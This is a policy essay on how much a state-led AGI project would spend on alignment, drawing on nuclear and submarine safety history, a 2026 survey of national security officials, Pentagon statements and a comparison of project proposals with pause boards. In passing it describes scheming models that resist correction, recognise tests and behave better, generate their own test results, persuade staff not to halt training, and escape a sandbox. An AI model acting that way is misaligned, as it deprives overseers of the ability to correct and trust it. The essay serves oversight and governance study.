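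The *Thresher*'s seawater system had about 3,000 silver-brazed joints. Rear Admiral Paul Sullivan told Congress in 2003 that the shipyard had tested 145 of them with ultrasound during the submarine's last overhaul, on the understanding that testing wouldn't delay the ship. About 14% were below standard. If the untested joints were similar, the submarine went to sea with about 400 substandard ones. The reactor's cooling pipes had stronger, welded joints because Rickover's organization insisted on them.

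Reactor safety rules may have contributed to the loss. After a shutdown, the procedure required the crew to close off the steam that might have driven the ship upward for a few more minutes. Naval Reactors later changed its procedures so that crews could restore power faster.

The Navy created SUBSAFE in 1963. The program covers only the systems that keep water out of a submarine and bring it back to the surface. A submarine can't dive without restriction until the Navy has certified these systems, and anyone who opens one for repairs has to document the work and have the system recertified. The manager responsible for a ship's cost and schedule can't waive a requirement unless independent engineers agree, and a separate safety office audits the result.

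Certification depends on what the Navy calls objective quality evidence, meaning measurements, tests or observations that others can verify. In *Engineering a Safer World* (2011), the safety engineer Nancy Leveson points out that this excludes estimates of accident probability, since nobody can check them. Stevens's team had reached a similar conclusion about bombs.

Between 1915 and 1963 the Navy lost 16 submarines to causes other than combat, about one every three years. It has lost one since, the *Scorpion* in 1968, which SUBSAFE had not certified. Better technology accounts for part of the improvement, since many of the earlier losses were primitive boats. The program has also needed correction. After a review in the mid-1980s found that discipline might be slipping, the Navy set up the independent safety office. In 2021 a metallurgist at a foundry in Washington State pleaded guilty to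 faking strength tests on steel for submarine hulls, which she had done for about thirty years without auditors catching her.

### What the safety work cost

No one seems to have published the share of the Cold War weapons budget that went to safety. The nearest figure in Stevens's history is the size of his team for designing safer weapons, which had a technical staff of six in 1969, when Sandia had several thousand employees. Other Sandia staff took part in the military's safety studies, and weapon designers also did safety work, so six is far below the true total. Stevens also says that Sandia saw no reason to reward a design for being safer than the standard required. Once a weapon met the threshold, designers competed on cost, size and weight.

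The cost of modifying old weapons is a little clearer. The White House budget office estimated that modifying the two most widely used Air Force bombs would cost $360 million. That is under 4% of the $10 billion or more the Air Force planned in 1979 to spend putting cruise missiles on its B-52s.

More recent budgets list some of this work separately as "surety", which covers safety, security and control over use. For fiscal year 2013, the Energy Department requested $7.58 billion for weapons activities, including $46.4 million (0.6%) for "enhanced surety", which develops new surety technology, and about $643 million (8.5%) for physically protecting the weapons sites. The 0.6% leaves out the cost of building existing safety features into weapons, so it can't be compared directly with the 6% of research compute that Anthropic used for safety. But the department requested nearly fourteen times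 as much for guarding its sites as for developing better weapon safeguards, and an AI project worried about spies could easily end up with a similar ratio of security to alignment spending.

Naval Reactors gets roughly $2 billion a year through the Energy Department. Its budget has lines for developing reactors, operating facilities and construction, but none for safety. The Navy doesn't publish a total for SUBSAFE, its submarine safety program, either. Such a total might be impossible to calculate, because when engineers must prove a valve is sound before installing it, their hours can't be sensibly divided between safety and building the submarine. A government AI project without a separate alignment budget could therefore be neglecting alignment or building it into all of its work. To tell which, outsiders would need to look at who can stop a training run or a release.

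### What carries over to AI

The nuclear engineers understood the physics of what they feared. LA-602 could exaggerate every danger and still calculate a safety factor above 1, and instruments could check whether a nuclear yield exceeded the limit of four pounds of TNT. Nobody has an equation that bounds what a scheming model might do, and researchers can't yet measure whether a model is scheming. If an official demanded a one-in-a-million guarantee for an AI system, very little evidence would support the number they received.

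Nuclear hardware was also easier to test than AI models are. Sandia could burn a circuit board and see what happened, whereas a model might recognize a test and behave better. The nearest nuclear parallel is the metallurgist who faked her results, since the inspectors' evidence came from someone with a reason to deceive them. If AI systems do most of the alignment research, a project will face this problem constantly, because the systems under suspicion may also produce the test results.

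In both nuclear and AI programs, support for safety depends partly on whether failures visibly harm the mission. A reactor accident at sea would have threatened the whole nuclear navy, whereas Strategic Air Command could keep faulty bombs on alert for years without visible harm to its work. A scheming model that behaved well in exercises would be more like the bombs, and its commanders would probably see alignment work as reducing readiness.

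Old models should be less of a problem than old bombs because developers replace their best models within months, while a warhead can stay in service for thirty years. A rule that applied only to new models would soon cover most of what a project used, so Peurifoy's refusal to sign is a better precedent for AI than the long campaign to modify old weapons. But reviewers would have months, or less, to understand each new system. SUBSAFE also began only after a disaster that the Navy survived, and a loss of control over AI might leave no one able to set up such a program.

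A state project could copy the Navy's arrangement fairly cheaply by giving one official a long fixed term, independent engineers and the power to stop a training run. That would protect alignment work from the kind of delay that kept the SRAM-A missile on alert. But alignment researchers don't have a workable answer to their problem, as six engineers at Sandia did within about four years. The official would still need a large research program to supply tests that could justify stopping a run.

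## What defense officials believe about losing control of AI

Rickover used his authority to delay a submarine because he believed one bad pipe could kill a crew. The head of a state AI project could have similar authority over training runs but never stop one, if neither they nor the officials who set their budget thought that losing control of a model was a real possibility.

Suppose a project can spend the next month on alignment instead of capabilities. Doing so would cut the risk of losing control by a tenth but add one percentage point to the chance that China gets ahead, and the director thinks the two outcomes are equally bad. With these made-up numbers, the director would choose alignment only if they put the risk of losing control above 10%. The month would lower that risk by 3.3 percentage points if it started at 33%, but by only 0.1 points if it started at 1%.

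### Three dangers that officials often merge

When defense officials talk about keeping AI under control, they may mean only that a weapon should work reliably, which mostly requires better data and more testing.

By "losing control," defense officials may also mean that people trust a machine too much. Biddle (2026), in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War*, retells a case that CNN reported in September. In the spring of 2026, an analyst at US Special Operations Command used a language model to write an intelligence report. The report wrongly indicated that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons program, and the military hurriedly prepared to intercept the ship by force. Biddle complains that people are transfixed by rogue AI and ignore a danger that arose under direct human supervision. The remedy is mostly procedure and training, such as having a second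 analyst check the original evidence.

Better sensors wouldn't help with a model that hides its aims and resists correction, and a careful analyst could still miss the deception. An official who worries about such a model has a strong reason to fund alignment research, because nothing else addresses the cause of this behavior.

The remedies overlap a little. Research that made models report their uncertainty accurately might have prevented the scare over the ship. But armed forces already know how to buy tests and training courses, so an official who worries only about faulty weapons or gullible analysts will probably buy those.

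### The survey of national security professionals

The best public evidence on these beliefs is *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026), a report from the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank. It gives the answers of 111 people to more than 70 questions. The foreword compares the exercise to the physicist Arthur Compton's task in 1942 of judging how likely an atomic bomb was to ignite the atmosphere. However, Compton's colleagues could calculate an answer, while these respondents were giving opinions.

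The institute sent 350 invitations through professional networks, asked participants to suggest others, and offered $150 for 30 to 50 minutes of work. Most answered online, and 16 answered in an interview. About 87% had worked for the US government, typically for ten years, and they included former undersecretaries and retired generals. Mauro (2026), in *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence*, quotes a project researcher who says that many still serve. Of those with government experience, 47% had worked in the Defense Department, which is about 45 of the 111. The survey therefore covers a wider group than defense officials, and more respondents named technology policy as their field (55%) than defense (35%).

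The survey defined AGI-like systems as AI with human-level knowledge and intelligence in all domains, and superintelligent systems as AI that significantly surpasses people in all of them. The question about loss of control was how likely AI was to operate outside human control within ten years. The Institute for Security and Technology's press release, *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), adds the words "with no way to regain it". Without those words, the OpenAI models that escaped their sandbox in July 2026 might already count as loss of control.

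| Question | Answers |
|---|---|
| When will AGI-like systems arrive? | Median 2032; 63% said by 2032 and 80% by 2035 |
| When will superintelligence follow? | Median 2038; 20 people said never |
| How likely is AI to operate outside human control within ten years? | Median 33%; the middle half ranged from 15% to 75% |
| How likely is AI to cause a catastrophe that kills more than 10 million people before 2050? | 40% of respondents said at least 5%; 26% said at least 10% |
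| How likely is AI to cause human extinction within 50 years? | Most said below 1% |
| How much risk of catastrophe should society accept for the benefits of leading in AI? | 35% said below 1%; 26% said 5% or more; 24% were too uncertain to say |

About 87% of respondents put the risk of losing control at 10% or higher, so nearly all of them would take the month in the example above. But their answers varied so widely that a committee of people like them could hold almost any view. When asked whether reliable warning signs would come before an AGI-like system, 39% were confident and 39% were skeptical. Seventeen of the 111 gave contradictory date ranges, such as a later year for a 10% chance of AGI than for a 50% chance. Many of these experts probably weren't used to putting numbers on such questions.

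People at the institute have overstated the result. The press release says that 33% of respondents expected AI to escape human control, when 33% was the median probability they gave. According to Mauro, the lead author said at the launch event that respondents were "very confident" it would happen, but a median of 33% means that at least half of them thought it probably would not.

The typical respondent saw a one-in-three chance of losing control of AI within ten years, but only about a quarter saw even a 10% chance of catastrophe over a much longer period. Many of them must think that AI could operate outside human control without killing millions of people. Those who did expect a catastrophe weren't necessarily thinking of a model that resists correction. When asked for the top three AI threats to national security, 72% of respondents included misuse by adversaries, such as AI-enabled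 biological or cyber weapons, and 39% included people gradually ceding decisions to AI.

### The 61% who saw too much risk

The finding that drew the most attention was that 61% of respondents who gave a definite answer to both questions put the risk of catastrophe at or above the level they considered acceptable. Only 56 of the 111 respondents did so. About 25 of them chose a higher range for the risk than for their tolerance, nine chose the same range for both, and 22 chose a lower range for the risk. Someone who chose the same range for both might have been thinking of a 1% risk and a 4% limit, so the firmer figure is the 45% whose estimate was clearly above their own limit.

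That is still a striking number of national security professionals who think their country is taking too much risk, but they don't necessarily want to stop. When the survey asked about the balance between speed and safety, 38% chose "balanced", 32% leaned toward safety or strongly favored it, and 29% leaned toward speed or strongly favored it. The difference between the last two groups is only three or four people, though the foreword describes the result as a tilt toward caution. Only 2% strongly favored speed, compared with 12% who strongly favored safety.

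Only 10% of the officials surveyed wanted to prioritize systems that are both general-purpose and highly autonomous, the kind frontier developers are working on. Most of the rest preferred systems with less autonomy, a narrower purpose, or both. Sixty-one percent wanted the United States to pursue arms control agreements on AI-enabled weapons, and 10% were opposed.

They also saw a lot to gain from AI. More than half of those who described its promise for humanity named health, about 30 people named faster scientific discovery, and over a quarter hoped for economic abundance or relief from work. Someone who expects AI to cure most diseases could reasonably tolerate more risk than someone who sees it mainly as a weapon.

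A budget based on these beliefs would probably fund testing first. About 74% of respondents gave model testing and evaluation one of the top two ratings for preventing a catastrophe, compared with 69% for technical safeguards, and international coordination came last. Testing counts as alignment research when it is meant to find hidden aims, but it can also mean checking that a targeting system works in fog. Several respondents thought the government couldn't do either kind of testing without relying on the companies that sell it AI. They wanted more public research on AI's weaknesses, and preferred sharing information with companies to a "Manhattan Project" that would deepen the government's reliance on a few firms.

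In written comments, some respondents called loss of control an underrated danger and said that no framework exists for acting on a warning sign. One expected safety to "continue to occupy a back seat". Others rejected the subject, saying that AGI and superintelligence aren't useful ideas for policy and that companies bend the definitions to attract investors. In the section for cybersecurity specialists, 26% thought it would be difficult or impossible to restore safe behavior once an AI agent had exceeded its limits, and 48% said it would depend entirely on how the system was built.

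The survey has serious limits. Respondents weren't a random sample, and people who already worry about AI are more likely to spend 50 minutes answering questions about it. According to the foreword, the sample size guards against bias in either direction, but a larger sample doesn't correct selection bias. The Future of Life Institute, which paid for the work, campaigns for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe. Its involvement may have influenced who took part and what the survey asked, though that doesn't make the answers false. Respondents also all saw the answer options in the same order, which can favor the options near the top.

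The survey closed on July 15, 2026, six days before OpenAI disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face. The lead author is sure that the summer's incidents would have influenced the results, most likely by raising the estimates for loss of control. Whether they would have changed anyone's views on speed is harder to guess, since an official could also take them as proof of how powerful a rival's AI might become.

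### What serving leaders say

The people who run the Pentagon's AI programs sound much less worried. Jacob Coxon, who had just left Anthropic, warned that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. "It's easy to get caught up in this sort of doom loop," Emil Michael, the department's chief technology officer, said in response at a defense industry conference on September 10, 2026. He added that fears about jobs, data centers and change had "coalesced in one well-written tweet". Claims Journal's *Top Pentagon Official Rejects Anthropic Researcher’s AI Warning* (2026) reports that he expected the free market, cooperation within the industry and engagement with the government to limit the harm.

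Michael does take the risk of misuse seriously. In June he called the weaponization of models concerning and said that companies have a responsibility to guard against it (Stassis, 2026, *AI companies have a responsibility to safeguard models against exploitation*). His faith in the market is harder to defend for models that resist correction, because customers can't penalize a company for a fault they never see.

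Other leaders see caution mainly as a way to lose the AI race. In January the Department of War (2026), the administration's name for the Defense Department, issued an AI strategy that describes the military's adoption of AI as "a race". GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document* reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth promised to "eliminate bureaucratic barriers" so that the United States would lead in military AI. In September the Pentagon's top AI officer answered calls for a slowdown by saying that "unilateral disarmament is the wrong approach". He was speaking as the department's chatbot service, GenAI.mil, passed two million users in a week, according to *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026). With that many users, mistakes like the one about the Chinese ship may become a more frequent problem than rogue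 models.

The January strategy states that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Tkeshelashvili and colleagues quote this as evidence of the department's priorities. But the surrounding passage is about adopting AI quickly, and "alignment" may refer to agreement between offices or procedures rather than the behavior of models. Al Majalla's *From development to doctrine* describes the strategy as an order to quickly put AI into almost everything the military does. Either reading shows impatience, but only the one about model behavior would show that Pentagon leaders considered the alignment problem and decided to accept the risk.

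The Department of War's new vocabulary may make it harder to tell what its officials believe about losing control of AI. On November 13, 2026, following the president's order in September, the department renamed its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office the Super Intelligence Office. Its head, Cameron Stanley, said the office's mission was to use "sovereign Super Intelligence to ensure decisive military superiority", according to Newsroom America's *Department of War Renames CDAO as Super Intelligence Office* (2026). Some experts call the term more aspirational than accurate, according to *What AI’s rebrand to ‘super intelligence’ means for the Pentagon* (Terrill, 2026).

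The president's order also told agencies not to acknowledge the term "artificial intelligence". If an official now warns about losing control of super intelligence, colleagues could think the warning is about the chatbot they use at work. *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (Vincent, 2026) reports that outside experts have urged the renamed office to publish as much about its work as its predecessor did.

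Michael's views matter beyond the Pentagon because he is one of four officials whom Trump chose to lead the Super Intelligence Force, according to *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (Stan, 2026). *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026), though, names only the intelligence director and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission. The force has no budget, so it can't pay for alignment research itself. It has 120 days to finish its work, according to *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026). The report on AI risk that it commissioned from the president's science advisers should be better evidence of what officials think than remarks at a conference.

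Public remarks may also understate what officials believe. Michael helped lead the Pentagon's failed contract talks with Anthropic, so he had little reason to endorse a warning from one of its former engineers. The survey kept its answers confidential, and the Institute for Security and Technology observes that respondents' strong support for mandatory regulation hasn't led to many public calls for it. The survey and the speeches probably differ in part because officials don't feel free to say everything they believe in public. But officials who privately fear losing control of AI won't increase the share of spending that goes to alignment if they never argue for the money.

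### The AI Futures Steering Committee

The defense act for fiscal 2026 required the Pentagon to set up an AI Futures Steering Committee by April 1, 2026, under the deputy secretary and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The committee has to propose a policy for evaluating, adopting and governing AI more advanced than any that exists now, including AGI, and for reducing its risks. It also has to forecast how the technology will develop and assess how rivals are pursuing it. Its report to Congress is due by January 31, 2027.

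The committee appears to have published nothing so far. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues group it with other measures meant to help the Pentagon adopt AI faster. That seems a bit harsh, since the law includes risk in the committee's duties and its members are senior enough to change a budget. But the committee could satisfy Congress with a plan for more reliability testing and never discuss a model that works against its operators. It is also a planning body, so even a report full of warnings would lead to alignment research only if somebody else paid for it.

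### What Chinese military writers worry about

Chinese generals don't take part in American surveys, so outsiders rely on what military authors publish. Kania's *Battlefield Singularity* (2017) found that some thinkers in the People's Liberation Army (PLA) expected combat between machines to become too fast for humans to follow. Fedasiuk's *Chinese Perspectives on AI and Future Military Capabilities* (2020) described Chinese experts' concerns about strategic stability, such as the danger of AI helping to start an accidental war. Bresnick's *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (2024) reviewed dozens of Chinese-language journal articles and found that they focused heavily on technical obstacles, including poor data and AI that commanders couldn't trust.

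Most of what defense officials say about losing control of AI concerns unreliable weapons and the speed of war. China's diplomats have described a machine that resists correction more clearly. In a 2018 paper for United Nations talks on autonomous weapons, they listed five defining features of such weapons. One was that nobody could stop the weapon once it had started, and another was that it could teach itself to exceed what people expected of it. A weapon had to have all five features to count, which excluded nearly everything that armies were building. The paper shows that Chinese officials had thought about uncontrollable machines and had found a way to condemn them while barely restricting the Chinese military.

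Journal articles are weak evidence of what PLA commanders believe. The writers are often academics, censors review the articles before publication, and studies of them mostly cover work written before AI agents could do much. In November 2026 the Communist Party's theory journal *Qiushi* published a much starker warning about AI escaping human control, but it doesn't represent the army's views. Purchasing records may be a better guide to the PLA's priorities. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues cite a 2026 review of these records that found a sustained interest in detecting American ships and satellites.

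The PLA has a political reason to care whether AI systems obey, because the Chinese Communist Party insists on absolute control of its army. A model with its own aims would violate that principle as much as a disloyal general would. This could make Chinese leaders more willing than American ones to fund work on obedient AI, though the published studies don't show that it has.

### What Trump and Xi said about human control

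In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Of the American professionals surveyed, 96% also said that humans must make any such decision. The 2026 talks between Trump and Xi touched on a wider range of AI risks but produced less definite language.

Axios reported that after a summit in September, the United States announced a dialogue on AI with China and a channel for discussing AI incidents. The two presidents discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details, while China said in its account that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", according to Thorbecke (2026), in *The AI arms race has a new front*. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent went further, saying the leaders had agreed that humans must always take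 part in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reported that no written statement from the talks contained that agreement.

Bessent's version is about who makes a decision. It would rule out a weapon that chooses its own targets with nobody involved, but it wouldn't have prevented the scare over the Chinese ship, where people were in charge throughout. China's phrase is broad enough to cover a model that resists correction, although neither government has explained how it would keep such a model under control. An officer who approves every strike has little control if a deceptive model chooses what the officer sees. Both countries would need the results of alignment research to keep the promise with more capable AI, but none of the reported statements commits either of them to pay for it.

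## Alignment provisions in proposals for a government-led AGI project

A government that set up its own AGI project could commit to alignment research in the law that created the project. Since 2023, a congressional commission, former officials and several research groups have published plans for such projects. None of the eight main plans sets a minimum share of spending for alignment, but most mention alignment. A few would let someone pause the work until there was better evidence that it was safe, which could protect alignment research better than a budget allocation.

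### Proposals built around a race

The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, made the shortest and best-known proposal. In 2024 it recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI (quoted in Hastings-Woodhouse). It asked Congress for multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data center companies, and for the Pentagon's top priority rating, which makes suppliers fill a project's orders before anyone else's. The recommendation doesn't mention safety, alignment or keeping control of the resulting AGI, and it doesn't name anyone who could halt the program. Congress could add these provisions in a bill, but if it adopted the text as it stands, the program director's only written duty would be to win the race.

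Aschenbrenner worries much more about safety but also commits the government to very little. In "IV. The Project", a chapter of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, he predicts that the leading labs will "voluntarily" merge into a government effort by 2027 or 2028, perhaps as contractors, as Boeing is for the Pentagon. A few hundred researchers would move to a secure site. He presents this mainly as a forecast, though he also calls it the only sane option.

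Aschenbrenner argues for a government chain of command because he expects superintelligence to be a weapon, and nobody would let a chief executive command the nuclear arsenal. He says that laws, courts and generals who refuse illegal orders have long restrained the US government, whereas the special governance structures of AI labs collapsed when first tested. (He probably means OpenAI's board, which fired Sam Altman in November 2023 and took him back within days.) The government's restraints are good safeguards against a coup but do much less for alignment, because ordering a risky training run is legal, and a general who would refuse to fire on protesters would have no grounds to refuse that order. Aschenbrenner reserves no money or computing power for alignment and relies on the people in charge to take it seriously.

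*America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025), a report by the consultancy Gladstone AI based on more than 100 interviews, comes closest to specifying an alignment budget. It recommends that the project set aside "a significant compute and talent budget" for methods of controlling superintelligence, but doesn't say how much. Under this plan, investors would continue to finance capabilities in return for a share of the profits, while the government would pay for control research, security and oversight, which investors have little reason to support.

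This arrangement would give control research its own source of money, but Congress and investors would set their budgets separately, so alignment's share of spending would shrink whenever investors spent more and Congress didn't.

The Energy Department would supervise the project and companies would do the daily work. Major decisions, such as starting a training run likely to produce a powerful weapon, would need approval from several leaders, each representing a different concern, like strategy, security or control. Harris and Harris also relay a former intelligence executive's idea of an ombudsman for AI control, a full-time expert with some authority over development who would report directly to the project's leaders. Overseers would talk to researchers directly, because lab insiders complained that some companies use their policy staff to filter what officials hear. But Harris and Harris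 don't specify how many leaders must approve a decision or which decisions count as major, so it isn't clear whether the leader representing control could block a training run or would be outvoted.

### Proposals that start from safety or public benefit

*A Manhattan Project for AI Safety* (2023), by Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, proposes a project mainly intended to make AI safe. Officials in the Energy Department or another civilian agency would compel OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind to work together on alignment research. Companies could extend their existing models freely. To build somewhat stronger ones, they would have to disclose their plans and accept safety tests and outside audits. They could do the riskiest training only in government data centers cut off from outside networks. Academics would get access to large models to study their internal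 workings.

Hammond also wants the government to train models far more powerful than companies would find profitable, some of them deliberately bad, so that researchers might "catch an unfriendly AI in the act". This makes the alignment share very hard to predict. If every chip that trains a dangerous model for study counts toward alignment, the share could be close to 100%, but training those models would also advance capabilities, and Hammond accepts some risk of producing a superintelligence by accident. His 2023 estimate that several billion dollars would buy an early look at future models is also out of date. That sum might still pay for one very large training run, but companies now have so many chips and so much unpublished knowledge that it probably wouldn't put the government years ahead of them.

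Chessen and Martell (2025) also criticize a race. In *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence*, they instead propose a public, civilian program like Apollo that would spread AI through the whole economy. Martell was the Pentagon's first chief digital and AI officer, and Chessen is a former diplomat. The fourth of their seven goals is to "invest heavily in evidence-based safety and security research", partly because the public would lose trust in AI after serious accidents.

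Chessen and Martell estimate that a program on Apollo's scale would cost about $100 billion a year today. If the promise to spend "heavily" on safety and security meant a tenth of that, officials could keep it while spending nearly all of the $10 billion on guarding model weights. Chessen and Martell don't give anyone the power to stop a training run or the job of checking how the money is spent.

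### Proposals that would buy time

The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit known for its 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, uses the name Plan B for a strategy in which the US government first builds a long lead over rival AI projects. Marsh writes in *Early US policy priorities for AGI* that the government would work with willing developers and sabotage uncooperative ones, such as Chinese projects, until it was at least a year ahead. It would build the most capable AGIs it could control, then use up the lead on automated alignment research.

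A merged project might never get that far ahead. If it did, and its leaders kept to the plan, alignment researchers would get at least four times as long as the three-month pause in the earlier example. But Marsh doesn't say who would have to start using the lead for alignment work, or how outsiders would know they had started.

Marsh regards Plan B as a fallback. He much prefers Plan A, an agreement between the United States and China to slow down, which he thinks would cut the existential risk from AI by half or more. He doubts that a purely American Manhattan Project would solve alignment, especially if its leaders didn't prioritize it. He wrote as a guest, so these aren't the AI Futures Project's official views, but the group published its own version of Plan A, *AI 2040*, in July 2026. In it, the two governments delay superintelligence until 2040. The researchers think people can't prevent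 superintelligence but can slow it down enough to prepare, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). Their rough alignment roadmap, summarized in *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap*, is advice for a responsible private company, so a state project would still need its own.

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) has the most specific voting rules. Nine countries would found the project: the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. They would hire one or more companies to develop AGI and would stop frontier training outside the project. The United States would hold 52% of the votes, enough to decide most questions alone. Major decisions would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of at least six founders.

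Deploying a model would be a major decision, and so would limiting what developers train it to value. The list of major decisions doesn't include how much alignment research to do or whether to start or pause a training run, so the United States could decide both by itself. A supermajority would have to agree on a responsible scaling policy, which could require pauses, but Forethought leaves the policy's contents to the members.

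The draft treaty attached to the proposal omits the requirement for six founders to agree, possibly by mistake. Companies and additional countries could buy up to 23% of the shares, but companies wouldn't get votes. If companies bought all of these shares and only voting shares counted, the United States would have 52 of 77 votes, or 67.5%, and without the requirement it could make even major decisions alone. The other founders would still have access to kill switches for the data centers, which Forethought includes in case the United States tries to take over the project.

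### Hastings-Woodhouse's seven safety features

Hastings-Woodhouse asks how to make a national project safer if the US government has already taken direct control of AGI development, and her answers are much more detailed than those in the other plans. She doesn't argue for or against such a project.

The most important feature of Hastings-Woodhouse's proposal is a board of civilian technical experts, created by law and with binding authority. The board would have to approve any training run at a new scale of computing power, and any use of a new model for research inside the project. Its members would be appointed much like those of the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which oversees safety at nuclear weapons sites. The president nominates up to five members, the Senate confirms them, and no more than three can belong to the same party. That board can only make recommendations, which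 the Energy Department may reject. Hastings-Woodhouse wants the AI board to have powers closer to those of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses power plants. The AI board would judge technical safety and leave strategy to others. Choosing its members would be difficult, because people disagree about who is an expert on AI risk and many accomplished machine learning researchers have barely studied the subject.

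Under the pause protocols, any technical worker who suspected an imminent danger could halt a training run, much as anyone on a Toyota assembly line can stop production. The worker would go to a designated senior colleague, who would have no contact with the model so that it couldn't persuade them not to stop the run. The worker might have to justify the halt to the compliance and risk teams within an hour, and a credible warning would reach the board a few hours later. The president could also order a halt, but only the board could decide whether to resume. Hastings-Woodhouse admits that a saboteur could abuse this system, but requiring senior approval for longer pauses should limit the damage.

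Planned pauses would probably do more for alignment. The project would pause before a model's main training, after it, before staff use the model internally, and before the model gets access to more systems, data or computing power. Each time, the technical team would have to present a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-backed argument that continuing is safe enough. Work would resume only if the team persuaded a supermajority of the board. Hastings-Woodhouse doubts that anyone can yet write a complete safety case for models much more advanced than those of 2025, so she expects long delays.

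A team that can't continue without evidence has a strong reason to fund the research that might supply it. Suppose a project normally spends 5% of its labor on alignment, and the board delays its next model for three months of the year. If the project moved half its labor to alignment during the delay, the alignment share for the year would be about 16%. If everyone moved to smaller capabilities experiments that didn't need the board's approval, the share would stay at 5% or fall. Hastings-Woodhouse doesn't say what the idle staff and chips should do, which is a serious gap.

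Hastings-Woodhouse's dissent channel is for less urgent disagreements. An employee or contractor who thought a safety test was inadequate could take the matter to a three-person panel from outside their chain of command, as staff at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission can. The panel would have to try to resolve the dispute, and a surrogate could present the case to keep the dissenter anonymous. Whistleblower law currently protects contractors who report "a substantial and specific danger", which is hard to demonstrate when a model might be scheming. She suggests also protecting people who reasonably believe that speaking up would make a catastrophe less likely.

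Four other features would mostly supply information:

- Technical teams would report dangerous abilities at regular intervals, after each set increase in computing power, and whenever an ability on a fixed list appeared. Urgent warnings would travel through something like CRITIC, a system from 1959 that rushes intelligence to the president.
- One team would audit the project's safety practices, while another would estimate the chance of a catastrophe at each checkpoint.
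- A separate geopolitics division would track rivals and plan for crises, including an American pause.
- A government laboratory would develop ways to verify that other countries were keeping an agreement to limit AI.

The remaining feature, the plan for automated research, comes closest to addressing the alignment share. Safety teams would write the plan and the board would approve it. It would limit automated researchers' authority and how much they could speed up development, because a thirtyfold speedup might require thirty times as many hours of human review. It would also list the safety problems they should work on. But the list wouldn't reserve any compute for those problems, so a director could endorse it and still give them only 1% of the project's compute.

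| Proposal | Who leads | Who can stop it | Reserved for alignment | How compliance would be checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US-China Commission | Executive branch, through company contracts | Not specified | Nothing | Not specified |
| Situational Awareness (Aschenbrenner) | Government, with merged labs | Government chain of command | No set amount | Existing checks on government |
| Harris and Harris | Companies, supervised by the Energy Department | Several leaders with different duties | A "significant" budget | Direct contact with researchers, whistleblowers, an ombudsman |
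| Foundation for American Innovation (Hammond) | Companies, supervised by a civilian agency | Officials, for the riskiest training | Compulsory joint research, no amount | Official oversight, testing, outside audits |
| Chessen and Martell | Civilian federal program | Not specified | "Heavy" investment, shared with security | Not specified |
| Marsh (Plan B) | US government with willing developers | Not specified | A lead of a year or more | Not specified |
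| Forethought | Nine founding countries, with a US majority | The United States by vote, other founders by kill switch | No set amount | Supermajority votes, a scaling policy |
| Hastings-Woodhouse | US government | Technical staff briefly, the president, the board | A research plan, no amount | Auditors, risk team, inspector general |

### An ambiguous result and a close rival

Aschenbrenner describes one of the hardest decisions a project could face. Its leaders are considering delaying the next training run by three months because some alignment tests look ambiguous. Then they receive intelligence that China has stolen the model's weights and is racing ahead. He isn't confident that a government would handle this competently, but he thinks startups would do worse.

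Under the Commission's recommendation, the project would almost certainly continue, since its mandate is to race. In Aschenbrenner's version, the president or an appointee would decide, with no rule favoring either choice. Chessen and Martell's proposal also has no such rule, though its emphasis on diplomacy might lead someone to contact Beijing first.

Harris and Harris would ask the leaders responsible for strategy, security and control to decide what to do with a suspect model. Their report discusses a close race in which nobody fully trusts the control methods, but the public version redacts the answer. Elsewhere they favor actively delaying China's progress and building only narrow tools until researchers can control broader systems, so they might try both in such a race. Hammond would probably keep the model in its isolated data center for more study, but he doesn't explain how long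 officials should wait if a rival is close.

Plan B would no longer work, because the project wouldn't have a year to spare. Marsh thinks the US might then try to dominate China with superintelligence, hand control to AIs that could be misaligned, or seek a late deal that would be harder to verify. In Forethought's project, the United States could vote alone to continue training but would need other founders' consent to deploy the model. One of them might also use a kill switch, though that would be an extraordinary step against an ally during a race.

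Only Hastings-Woodhouse provides a clear default for ambiguous results. Because such a result doesn't show that a model is safe, the project would pause at the next checkpoint unless a supermajority of the board voted to continue. Her geopolitics division would already have a plan for telling China about the pause, with evidence of the danger if possible, and for proposing a treaty.

The supermajority requirement could make a big difference. If each member of a five-person board independently had a 60% chance of voting to continue, the project would continue 68% of the time under simple majority rule, but only 34% of the time if it needed four votes. Real members wouldn't vote independently, because they would all have heard the same alarming news about China. Hastings-Woodhouse acknowledges that fear of falling behind could make the board accept more risk, even though strategy isn't the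 board's job.

The news might also be wrong. Several Manhattan Project scientists later concluded that mistaken estimates of German and Soviet progress had made the work less cautious. Hastings-Woodhouse would separate the geopolitics division from the developers because people who want to go faster have a motive to exaggerate how close a rival is. But the president's appointees would oversee both groups, and they may want to go faster too.

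### When the president can waive the rule

A pause rule is useful only when somebody powerful wants to continue. If that person can waive the rule, the project will pause mainly when nobody important objects, and it would probably have paused then anyway.

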